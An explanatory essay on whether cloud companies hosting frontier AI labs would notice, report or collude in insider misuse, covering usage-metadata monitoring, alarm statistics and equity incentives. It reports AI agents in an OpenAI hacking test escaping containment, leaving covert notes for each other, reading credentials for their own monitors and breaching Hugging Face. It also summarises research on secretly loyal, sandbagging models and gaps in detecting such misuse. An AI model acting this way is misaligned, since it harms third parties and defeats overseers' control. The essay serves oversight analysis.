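# Would cloud companies police misuse by insiders at the AI labs they host?

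## Hyperscalers, partner labs and the misuse in question

A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that rents out computing power from its data centres. Its customers, called tenants, run their own work on its machines. Some of the biggest tenants are now frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both rely on hyperscalers for much of their computing power. Hyperscalers also own shares in labs, earn revenue from them and promise them privacy.

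People inside a lab could misuse its best systems to make money, win political influence or, at worst, seize power. If they did so on rented machines, the hyperscaler might notice. It could then intervene, stay silent or join in.

### What a lab rents, and from whom

Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for users) is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The article describes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before listing its shares.

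A lab that owned its data centres would have no outside host, and OpenAI tried to build its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI staff spent much of 2025 scouting American sites for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts each. They then found that OpenAI would pay a significant premium to borrow the money, and that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI compromised at one Texas site. SB Energy, in which OpenAI and SoftBank have both invested, builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI designs what goes inside, including how the chips connect, so a lab can know the machines it rents at least as well as their owner does.

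Those machines run a lab's private work as well as its public product. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's own chips across three states. Most of them handled users' requests. Anthropic switched some to training in the evenings and paused the training when daytime traffic picked up. So even an experiment unknown outside Anthropic uses Amazon's chips and draws power in Amazon's buildings.

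As of late 2026, Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* describes all three as investors in Anthropic. The three companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee on each sale.

OpenAI's list of hosts is longer. It used only Microsoft's cloud until the summer of 2024, when it began to use Oracle's, and it signed with Google in the spring of 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *WSJ*, a Greek summary of American reporting. Sowa, in *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, citing CNBC, adds Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Smaller compute providers (a compute provider is any company that rents out computing power for AI) have joined them. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a six-year contract with TensorWave. Microsoft is the established backer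 among OpenAI's hosts, and Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters and the Financial Times, calls OpenAI "Microsoft-backed". Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models ended in 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft now all offer them.

A partner lab is a frontier AI developer that rents computing power from a hyperscaler that also invests in it or shares its revenue. Anthropic is a partner lab of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI is a partner lab of at least Microsoft. Google DeepMind falls outside the question because the lab and its cloud provider are the same company.

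In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the company's admission that relying on so few suppliers "could give rise to conflicts of interest". The conflict Anthropic means is that a hyperscaler might treat it too harshly, for instance by giving it less compute. Insider misuse raises the opposite worry, that a hyperscaler with a stake in a lab will be too lenient with it.

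### What insider misuse would look like

Insider misuse occurs when a lab's own staff or leaders use its systems or computing resources for unauthorised or illegitimate ends, including gaining power. The term covers quite different kinds of conduct, as three invented cases illustrate.

A lab's chief executive could misuse a model months before its public release. The executive could ask for an unmonitored account, on the ground that it saves time, and use it to plan a favoured candidate's campaign or to trade ahead of the market. Only the purpose would be improper, because the executive would already have every password needed.

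Suppose a few engineers alter the next model itself by adding training data that teaches it to favour one person's interests whenever it can do so undetected. The model passes its tests, and the lab sells it to companies and government offices with the hidden loyalty intact. The harm happens where the model is used, perhaps years later, but the engineers did the work that caused it on chips rented from the cloud company.

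The remaining case is closer to ordinary theft. An employee who can schedule jobs reserves several thousand chips under the name of a real project and runs something else on them, such as a private model or a hacking campaign.

### How far it could go

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how misuse of this kind could end in the overthrow of a government and identifies three risk factors.

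One risk is called singular loyalty, which means that AI systems answer to one leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or leak it. If these AI systems replace those people, that check disappears.

Another is secret loyalty, the second case above on a larger scale. A chief executive might tell the lab's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually an army would buy a system descended from them. The authors think this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in April 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. They expect it to get much easier once AI systems do the research, since no human colleague would need to touch the code. They also doubt that outside auditors, working with weaker AI than the lab's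 own, would catch it.

Another risk is exclusive access, where a handful of people hold far stronger tools for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking than everyone else. There may be fewer labs as costs rise, and fewer people inside each one as work is automated. The paper notes that senior figures can influence how a lab divides its compute and may steer more of it to their own projects. They could also hide their capabilities, for example by instructing a secretly loyal model to underperform when outsiders evaluate it.

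The factors reinforce each other. A leader whose AI staff obey openly can order them to plant a secret loyalty, and exclusive access makes that loyalty harder for anyone else to find.

This is reasoning about scenarios, since all three factors depend on AI well beyond what existed when the paper was written. The first two also require governments or armies to deploy the systems, but exclusive access does not. That makes it the most relevant factor for a hyperscaler, because someone could build up that advantage almost entirely inside a data centre, before any government bought anything.

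Forethought gives compute providers no role in preventing this misuse. Its recommendations go to AI developers, governments and "independent actors". Its closest proposal is that labs share information about who uses their systems, for what and with how much compute. The recipients would be the lab's own employees, officials, legislators from all major parties, AI safety institutes and auditors, and where possible academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists. The list leaves out hyperscalers, although a company that bills for chips must already know something about how much compute a lab uses. Forethought does want the supply of chips and compute spread among more companies and countries, but that is a different aim from having suppliers monitor the labs. The omission could be an oversight, or it could reflect a fair suspicion that a cloud company that owns shares in a lab would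 be bad at policing it.

### Why anyone outside the lab matters

Most of the misuse described so far would involve systems that a lab has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They warn that this could let a lab accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it.

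Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why misuse inside a lab is hard to detect. When a lab releases a product, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal system, so outsiders learn only what the lab chooses to tell them. Internal versions also often have fewer restrictions. Labs use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite a system's instructions and give it a harmful goal. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside oversight with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drugs, where companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

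By January 2026, laws had begun to cover AI labs' internal use of their own systems, but only to a limited extent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use and provide for quarterly summaries of it. But neither defines "extensively", a key term in deciding when requirements apply, and neither provides a way to independently verify what a lab reports. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for pure scientific research, but lets the developer judge when a change is big enough to require a new assessment. A bill in the US Congress would let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would already need to know which company to investigate, and could not take enforcement action against a system that was never released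 outside the company.

Stix and colleagues are more hopeful about the wording. They read over 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public release. Even if a court agreed, a regulator would still have to find out that there was something to ask about.

For now, employees are the most likely source of a warning, and California protects some of them when they speak up. If Forethought is right about automation, labs will have fewer employees, and those who remain will be closer to the leadership. The hyperscaler would still be running the machines from outside the lab, though it is hardly independent.

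### Who the wrongdoer is

In the rogue employee case, someone acts against the lab, and the lab's leaders would want to know. The clearest example is an engineer who steals chip time. Here the hyperscaler and the lab have the same interest. The hyperscaler can protect the lab, and probably please it, with little more than a phone call.

In the leadership case, the people who control the lab are misusing it, so the same phone call would tip them off. To do any good, the hyperscaler has to go past its own customer to the board or the authorities, which puts its stake and its revenue at risk. Forethought considers leaders the greatest source of danger from secret loyalties. If that is right, hyperscalers can act most easily in the less dangerous case.

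Owning shares in a lab may give a cloud company little power to police misuse there. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest backers, but according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, its shares carry no votes and it has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that the seven co-founders, by majority vote, will direct a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on key corporate matters, while an independent body elects most of the board. Amazon therefore could not vote out a co-founder who misused the lab's AI. It could still raise concerns with the directors chosen by the independent body, so it may have someone to contact at the lab even if the lab's leaders are responsible for the misuse.

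Some cases are mixed, such as one co-founder hiding misuse from the other six. How to classify them depends on whether the people who control the lab would want to know about the misuse.

A hyperscaler will often be unable to tell whether an engineer is using the chips without permission or the chief executive ordered the run, because a very large job under an unfamiliar project name looks the same in both cases. If it asks, an honest lab and a dishonest one can both answer that the work is confidential research. The hyperscaler may therefore have to decide whom to call before it knows who is responsible for the job.

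### The three responses

A hyperscaler that suspects misuse could respond in several ways. The mildest is to quietly call the lab's security staff or, if it suspects management, a director. It could also report the misuse to the authorities, which the law may in some circumstances require or forbid. The most drastic response is to cut service, either to one suspicious job or to the whole account. Each step is more disruptive and harder to reverse than the last. If Amazon shut off every chip Anthropic rents, it would also cut off many people who use Claude for ordinary work, and a lab with several hosts might carry on elsewhere.

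A hyperscaler stays silent if it notices misuse and says nothing, but also if it accepts a thin explanation because it would rather not hear a better one, or never builds the tools that would show it the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases from one in which the hyperscaler saw nothing.

A hyperscaler joins in when it gives help that an ordinary tenant would not get, with some idea of what the help is for. It might supply extra chips without recording them, delete usage records, or warn a lab's leaders that an investigator has been asking questions. Its executives might expect a share of what the scheme brings in. A hyperscaler that only keeps the machines running under the existing contract counts as silent, though the distinction matters less the more it knows.

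## What a hyperscaler can notice about a lab's use of its machines

What a hyperscaler knows about a lab comes first from the records it keeps to bill the lab, keep the machines running and spot fraud. These records are usage metadata, such as chip-hours, electricity use and network traffic, and don't include the lab's data or code. To suspect insider misuse from them, someone at the hyperscaler has to work out what kind of job is running, decide that it is odd for this customer and then rule out innocent explanations. Working out the kind of job is fairly easy, but ruling out innocent explanations from metadata alone is close to impossible.

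### The records a provider already holds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what compute providers collect about their customers. It draws on the providers' privacy policies and on conversations with them, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. The table lists the paper's main categories. A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on the same job.

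| Kind of record | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Names, billing address, network addresses, times of access | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Cluster records | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | The type and size of a job |
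| Machine records | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some did | The type and size of a job, in finer detail |
| Customer content | Code, data, model settings | No | What the job actually does |

Billing records are the hardest records for a customer to tamper with, since the provider makes them, but they are crude. Providers bill some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months. A lab that has reserved a block of chips presumably pays the same whether the chips are training a product or running somebody's private project. So the employee in the earlier example who steals chip time might not change the bill.

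Electricity and network traffic are more useful here. A working chip draws much more power than an idle one, and providers already track both power and traffic to keep their clusters healthy. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

### From records to a type of work

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of AI chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the internet. Serving a finished model to the public should look different, since requests come in and answers go out all day. They concluded that providers could probably recognise both kinds of work, at large scale, without seeing any code or data. Providers could immediately rule out most of their other customers because they are too small.

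A provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each, the time in use and the share of top speed usually reached in practice. The paper's example is a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. By its estimate, such a run would take 90 days on around 60,000 of the best chips then available. Few customers could attempt this, so the provider would know whom to ask. But the calculation gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer could have spent the same chip-hours on one giant model, on dozens of small ones or on serving users.

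By combining the two methods, a provider can roughly estimate how heavily a lab uses its own unreleased systems, which outsiders otherwise can't do. The amount of computing used to run a model roughly tracks how many copies are running and how fast. If a lab's chips are busy running models while little traffic passes between those machines and the public, much of the use must be internal. That would matter for the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. Heavy internal use would not by itself be evidence of misuse, because honest labs also run models in bulk to test them, produce training data and do research.

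As evidence of how accurate these inferences can be, Heim and colleagues cite classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy after training on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on other kinds of heavy computing, some using only power draw.

The paper gives several reasons this may not fully carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, whereas a commercial data centre has a messier mix. Patterns also change as labs adopt new training methods, so a classifier goes out of date. A customer with a strong motive to disguise its work would make the task harder. The paper adds that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

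A frontier lab's chip use also varies a lot in a normal week. Albergotti reported that Anthropic switches some Amazon chips to training in the evening, which would look very strange at an ordinary company. A stolen job on 3,000 of those million chips would take up 0.3% of them, probably far less than the usual change between day and night.

### Who ordered the work, and why

A hyperscaler that spots a large, unfamiliar job can use its customer records to identify the company that pays and the accounts that log in to the cloud service. But a lab of this size probably allocates its rented chips through its own scheduling software, so the provider might see only that the lab started a job. The names of the engineer and whoever approved the work would be in the lab's records.

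It is harder for a provider to learn why a lab is running a job. Heim and colleagues found that without direct access to the customer's code or data, a provider could not confirm even basic facts, such as what sort of data went into a model or whether the lab had run a particular safety test. Providers promise not to look at that content, and confidential computing can prevent them from doing so.

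Of the invented cases in the previous section, a hyperscaler is most likely to notice the employee who steals several thousand chips. Because this is a rogue employee case, the lab's leaders could also help by checking their own logs. An executive who uses an unmonitored account to plan a political campaign needs very little computing by a lab's standards, so the hyperscaler may see nothing unusual. Engineers who teach a model a secret loyalty change what it learns, but the training run could take the same chips, time and electricity as an honest one.

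So the usage records are most useful against theft of computing power and least useful against misuse by people who are authorized to use it. Heim and colleagues studied a different problem, whether providers could help enforce rules about large training runs. Providers can measure the size of a run, but whether a job is misuse usually depends on its purpose and on who agreed to it.

Anthropic has three hosts, and each holds records only of the work it hosts. A sudden drop in use at one host could mean that the lab has finished a project or moved the work elsewhere.

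### Whether misuse would stand out

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, discusses whether a cloud company could detect misuse by watching for unusual surges in the computing that customers use to run models. In principle, this could work for tasks that attract misuse and go better with a lot of computing, such as searching software for security holes. But Goemans and colleagues were unsure whether such misuse needs enough computing to stand out to a cloud provider, or will continue to.

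It is harder for a hyperscaler to tell whether a surge in use is misuse when the customer is a frontier lab than for cloud customers in general, because heavy use of AI models is the lab's business and the hyperscaler expects surges. Labs also have legitimate reasons to do alarming things, such as testing how well their models can hack.

Goemans and colleagues were more hopeful about combining signals. If a surge coincided with a warning from software that scans for dangerous content, the two together could justify inspecting specific logs. The researchers would make an exception for activity that fits the legitimate purposes of a customer whose identity the provider has checked, but that exception would cover nearly everything a frontier lab does. Combining signals this way also requires scanning content, and they question whether scanning at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially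 workable for customers who rent hardware and run their own models.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask a customer to declare what it intends to run, then check the declaration against usage records without reading the customer's content. A mismatch is more informative than a surge in usage because it shows a departure from the lab's own stated plan. The check would help most where that plan is honest and an employee has departed from it. It would help less if the lab's leaders were behind the misuse, since they also write the declaration.

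### How much an alarm is worth

A hyperscaler could still build an alarm from whatever combination of signals works best. Whether to believe it would depend on how rare misuse is as well as on the alarm's accuracy. The following numbers are invented.

Take a tenant-week, meaning one customer's activity over one week. Say that 1 tenant-week in 1,000 involves misuse. The alarm goes off in 80% of those weeks, and it misfires in 2% of innocent weeks. In 100,000 tenant-weeks there would be 100 with misuse, and the alarm would go off in 80 of them. It would also go off in 2% of the 99,900 innocent weeks, which is 1,998 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

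80 / (80 + 1,998) ≈ 0.04

So an alarm raises the hyperscaler's estimate of the chance of misuse from 0.1% to about 4%, a nearly fortyfold increase. But about 96 alarms in 100 would still be false.

Now the hyperscaler follows up. It asks the lab's security team about the job, and nobody there can match it to an approved project. Suppose that this result, coming after an alarm, is ten times likelier if there is misuse than if there is none. The real cases then count for ten times as much against the false ones:

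800 / (800 + 1,998) ≈ 0.29

The chance is now about 29%. Another independent piece of evidence, just as strong, would bring it to 80%.

False alarms are the main reason an alarm would be weak evidence of misuse. An alarm that caught every case of misuse but misfired in 2% of innocent weeks would be right only about 5% of the times it went off. Cutting the misfires to 0.2% while catching 80% of cases would raise that to 29%, without any follow-up. With misfires at 5%, the error rate that worried Heim and colleagues, an alarm would mean less than a 2% chance of misuse. These figures depend just as much on the assumed rate of misuse, and nobody knows the real rate. If misuse occurs in 1 tenant-week in 10,000, the original alarm would mean about a 0.4% chance of misuse.

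In this example, misuse ordered by the lab's leaders is much harder to detect than misuse by a rogue employee. If an employee is stealing computing time, the lab's security staff can look up the job and answer truthfully, so the follow-up has a likelihood ratio of ten to one. If the leaders ordered the work, they can call it confidential research, as an honest lab might. If that answer is equally likely with or without misuse, the hyperscaler's estimate of the probability of misuse stays at 4%, even after it has asked everything it reasonably could. It would then need evidence from someone the leaders do not control, such as an employee who comes forward or an outside victim.

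A hyperscaler would also get very little practice at detecting misuse. One lab produces 52 tenant-weeks a year, so at the rates above, the alarm would go off falsely about once a year for each lab and catch a real case about once every 24 years. After several false alarms, the staff would expect the next one to be false, and it usually would be. They would also see too few real cases to learn what misuse looks like.

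Misuse might last for months, so there may be many chances to detect it. But a legitimate project that looks odd in its first week will probably still look odd in its tenth, so ten alarms about the same job are much weaker evidence of misuse than ten independent signs would be.

A 4% chance that something is wrong may well justify a phone call, which does little harm if the suspicion is mistaken. Even a 29% chance is a weak reason to cut off a lab that many other people rely on, because there is still a 71% chance that nothing is wrong.

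### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they attacked Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. Although the incident was caused by AI agents rather than human insiders, it is useful for judging what a hyperscaler can notice. The unauthorised activity took place on a lab's own systems over many weeks, and there is a public record of who noticed it and when.

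The record comes mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing machines inside the research environment. Staff correctly identified the test the activity came from, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

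Another alert followed on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. This time the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At that point, the incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July.

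Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion through its own anomaly detection and did not yet know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal system roles, but nothing at first connected this with Hugging Face. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen login credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

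Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes how OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the closest to what a hyperscaler might face. OpenAI had the network activity, the code, the agents' messages and the staff who had set up the test, and it still let the test continue. A cloud company would have had the network activity at most. If it had called OpenAI to ask, it would presumably have been told that this was a known security test, which was true.

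OpenAI says that a monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system scans the models' written reasoning and their actions, which are customer content, so a hyperscaler with only usage metadata cannot run the same check.

OpenAI's report doesn't record a warning from a cloud provider, even in its closing timeline, although some of the activity involved rented machines. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a managed cloud service that OpenAI used, and may have exposed some of its internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI's own tool had raised its alert a few hours earlier, so a provider had little time to notice first.

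The attack on Hugging Face is more informative because it took days. The agents ran part of it from a customer's application on Modal, a compute provider. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform. To Modal, this may have looked like a customer's program running on compute the customer had paid for.

A cloud company may have noticed something even though the report doesn't mention it. OpenAI wrote the report to explain the technical lessons and may not have listed every message it received. A provider could also have seen something odd and said nothing. Later discoveries give some reason for caution about how complete the report is. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. Researchers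 told Reuters that this appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described, but OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

One detail of the incident does support having a hyperscaler watch. According to Axios, the secrets that the agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. People who run a lab may have similar access through their jobs, and could use it to weaken the lab's monitoring. They would find it much harder to alter a cloud company's own billing and network records.

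In another respect, the incident was an easier test than human misuse would be, because the agents' activity was conspicuous. Hugging Face's log of the attack has more than 17,000 entries, and inside OpenAI the agents crashed a service that other work depended on. An executive who logged in with a valid password and asked a model for help with a private scheme would probably have set off none of OpenAI's three alerts.

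## Equity stakes and revenue: what a hyperscaler loses by acting

A hyperscaler that notices something odd at a lab it hosts has reasons to keep quiet, because the lab is both a large customer and an investment. But it also has some reasons to act. As a part owner, it wants to know if somebody is stealing from the lab, and if other customers are waiting for capacity, it can afford to lose the lab's business.

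### The ties in figures

Microsoft's ties to OpenAI are the best documented. Accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party, so Microsoft must disclose how much it earns from OpenAI and how much OpenAI owes it. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 gave both figures and its stake in OpenAI. Infobae, an Argentine news site drawing on TechCrunch, reported newer figures from the quarterly filing of 28 October 2026. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* gives the same revenue and debt figures.

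The other rows of the table are based on company announcements and press reports from the dates shown. Most of these rows list promises to invest or spend, which can change or fall through. Azure is Microsoft's cloud business.

| Hyperscaler and lab | Stake or investment | Revenue, contracts and debts | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 25%; $11.9 billion paid of $13.0 billion promised | $24.1 billion of revenue in the year; $6.0 billion owed | June 2026 |
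| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% | $10 billion of revenue in the quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total; $7.2 billion owed | September 2026 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion promised | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure services | November 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested earlier; $5 billion more agreed, and up to $20 billion after that | Anthropic to spend over $100 billion in ten years | April 2026 |
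| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion, most of it conditional | Anthropic to use up to a million Google chips (October 2025) | April 2026 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, most of it conditional | A $38 billion contract, extended by $100 billion | February 2026 |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Mainly a landlord | A reported $300 billion over about five years | September 2025 |

Amazon's investment makes OpenAI a partner lab of Amazon as well as of Microsoft. Oracle is tied to OpenAI by a contract to supply computing power, and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres.

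Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, writes that much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of Azure credits. OpenAI spent the credits on training models, and Microsoft booked the usage as revenue. If credits were still the main source of that revenue, Microsoft would lose little real money by cutting OpenAI off, because most of the revenue would be its own investment coming back.

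Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion into OpenAI by September 2025, according to Parameter's *Microsoft MSFT stock cloud revenue soars*, and $11.9 billion by the following June. It therefore added $0.3 billion in nine months, against $24.1 billion of revenue in the year. OpenAI may still have been using older credits, but these figures suggest that most of what it now pays Microsoft comes from its own customers and other investors. Invested money returning as revenue could matter more at Amazon, which promised its OpenAI investment and won the larger contract at the same time.

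### How much of Microsoft depends on OpenAI

OpenAI supplied about 7% of Microsoft's $331 billion revenue in the year to June 2026, and its share rose to nearly 11% in the September quarter. Losing that revenue would hurt Microsoft but not put it out of business.

OpenAI brings in more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue by Bloomberg's estimate, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. A Taiwanese report by 余, *微軟AI營收首度揭密！OpenAI貢獻241億美元占比過半 依存度居高不下*, explains the calculation. Microsoft had said in the spring that its AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year. From that rate and the business's growth, Bloomberg estimated revenue of about $34 billion for the full year, which would make OpenAI's share about 70%. The estimate is rough because Microsoft has published the size of its AI business only twice.

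A board might care most about the 11%. But someone in the cloud business would presumably be the first to learn of a strange pattern in a lab's usage, and that person's results may depend far more on OpenAI than the company's do. The people with the evidence could therefore feel they can't lose OpenAI as a customer, even if Microsoft as a whole would be willing to.

Contracts for future years add to what a hyperscaler could lose. In its January 2026 results, Microsoft reported a backlog (revenue contracted for but not yet earned) of $625 billion. OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. That share is now out of date, though people still quote it.

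On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put the backlog at $678 billion. It gave no new percentage for OpenAI, but it did say that the backlog had grown by 84% in a year and by 25% without OpenAI. Those two growth rates are enough for an estimate. The backlog a year earlier was $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Even if none of that had been OpenAI's, the other customers' part could have grown only to:

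1.25 × $368 billion = $460 billion

OpenAI must therefore account for at least the remaining $218 billion, or 32%. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI already had some contracts in June 2025. Working back from the January figures in the same way puts its share at $25 billion to $30 billion at the end of 2024. If that had changed little by June 2025, OpenAI's share in June 2026 was about $250 billion, or 37%.

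The total barely changed after that. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts it at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, so a share somewhere above a third is still a reasonable guess. The summary also mentions one large new Azure commitment in the quarter. If a lab made it, Microsoft's dependence on labs has grown again.

The revenue in a backlog is less certain than it looks. Microsoft tells investors that estimating it can involve judgement about "potential renegotiation of commitments". A lab that felt betrayed could ask for easier terms or let a contract expire. So a hyperscaler can put future revenue at risk just by asking a lab awkward questions, even if it never cuts off service.

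### Why a large owner might keep watch

*Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) sets out economists' standard account of when a shareholder will monitor a company. A shareholder who monitors pays the whole cost, but all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings. A small shareholder therefore leaves monitoring to others, while a large one's share of the benefit may be enough to cover the cost.

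In a simplified form, an owner monitors if:

stake × chance of catching a problem × loss avoided > cost of monitoring

Suppose a theft by an employee would cost a lab $500 million, and a hyperscaler that spotted it in time could prevent the whole loss. A hyperscaler with a 24% stake would save $120 million, so it would be willing to spend $20 million on an investigation. An investor with a 2% stake would save only $10 million, so it would not, even though the investigation would leave the lab's owners as a group $480 million better off after its cost.

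That assumes that the theft is already under way. A hyperscaler deciding whether to build an alarm has to allow for how rarely it would catch anything. At the rates assumed in the previous section, an alarm would catch one real case per lab about every 24 years. The 24% owner's gain then averages:

0.24 × $500 million / 24 = $5 million a year

The equity stake would justify little more than a small monitoring team. The hyperscaler should spend more if staff at a frontier lab misuse the lab's systems more often than one week in a thousand, or if a theft would cost far more than $500 million. But nobody knows how often misuse happens, which makes it hard to ask for the money.

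Other investors would have even less reason to contribute. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its founding non-profit kept 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and everyone else, mostly employees and outside investors, held roughly 47%. They all benefit if Microsoft catches a thief, so they can leave the policing to Microsoft. Microsoft's stake has since fallen to 24% as OpenAI issued new shares, so a slightly larger part of any benefit now goes to others.

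Anthropic's three hosts all own shares in it, so they could free-ride on one another. If Google pays for an investigation that saves Anthropic a large sum, Amazon's shares gain value too. But Amazon can't rely on Google to notice a suspicious job on Amazon's chips, so free-riding is more likely with work that any investor could do, such as pressing the board for an independent audit.

The theory also assumes that a large shareholder can act on what it learns. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the shareholder can bid for the company and replace its managers, or negotiate with them informally. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so it could do little more than talk to the managers, and information about the company is therefore worth less to it as a shareholder.

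Still, Amazon doesn't need voting power to warn the lab's leaders about a rogue employee. If equity were the only consideration, a hyperscaler would report almost any theft it noticed but spend little on looking for more.

### What an owner stands to lose from a scandal

The same shares make it costly to expose misuse by a lab's leaders. If Microsoft revealed that OpenAI's leaders were using its models to rig an election, OpenAI might lose customers, staff and its chance of raising money. Microsoft would bear 24% of the fall in OpenAI's value.

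Silence might only postpone that loss, though, and the fall could be worse if the misuse went on for longer and people learned that Microsoft had known. Suppose that exposing the misuse today would cut the lab's value by $100 billion, and that the same misuse coming out in two years would cut it by $150 billion. An owner who thinks only of its shares will speak up now if:

chance that it comes out anyway > $100 billion / $150 billion

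The owner will keep quiet unless it thinks the story has at least a two-in-three chance of coming out anyway. If waiting would make the fall four times as large, the threshold drops to one in four.

In this calculation, the same choice best protects the shares of a 24% owner and a 2% owner, but a larger stake strengthens any temptation to keep quiet. If the chance of later exposure is 30%, speaking up costs a 24% owner $24 billion on paper, while silence costs it an expected $10.8 billion. Conscience or fear of prosecution has to outweigh the $13.2 billion difference. For a 2% owner, the difference is $1.1 billion.

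A larger stake gives a hyperscaler more reason to watch for thieves. It also gives the hyperscaler more reason to protect a lab's leaders if their misuse seems likely to stay secret. Shleifer and Vishny's argument supports only the first of these claims. Their large shareholder corrects managers who waste the company's money, which benefits all shareholders. Misuse by a lab's leaders might instead enrich the company at the public's expense, for instance if they used their models to win government contracts dishonestly. An owner would then gain from the misuse as long as it stayed secret.

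A hyperscaler with an equity stake in a lab probably has a reason to deal with misuse privately. It could approach an independent director, ask for the executive to leave and say nothing in public. That might well end the misuse, and the hyperscaler's shares in the lab would lose less value than after a public report. This could be good enough if the executive had only traded on inside information, but it would be a poor outcome if the executive had put a secret loyalty into a model that governments were already using, because those governments would need to be told.

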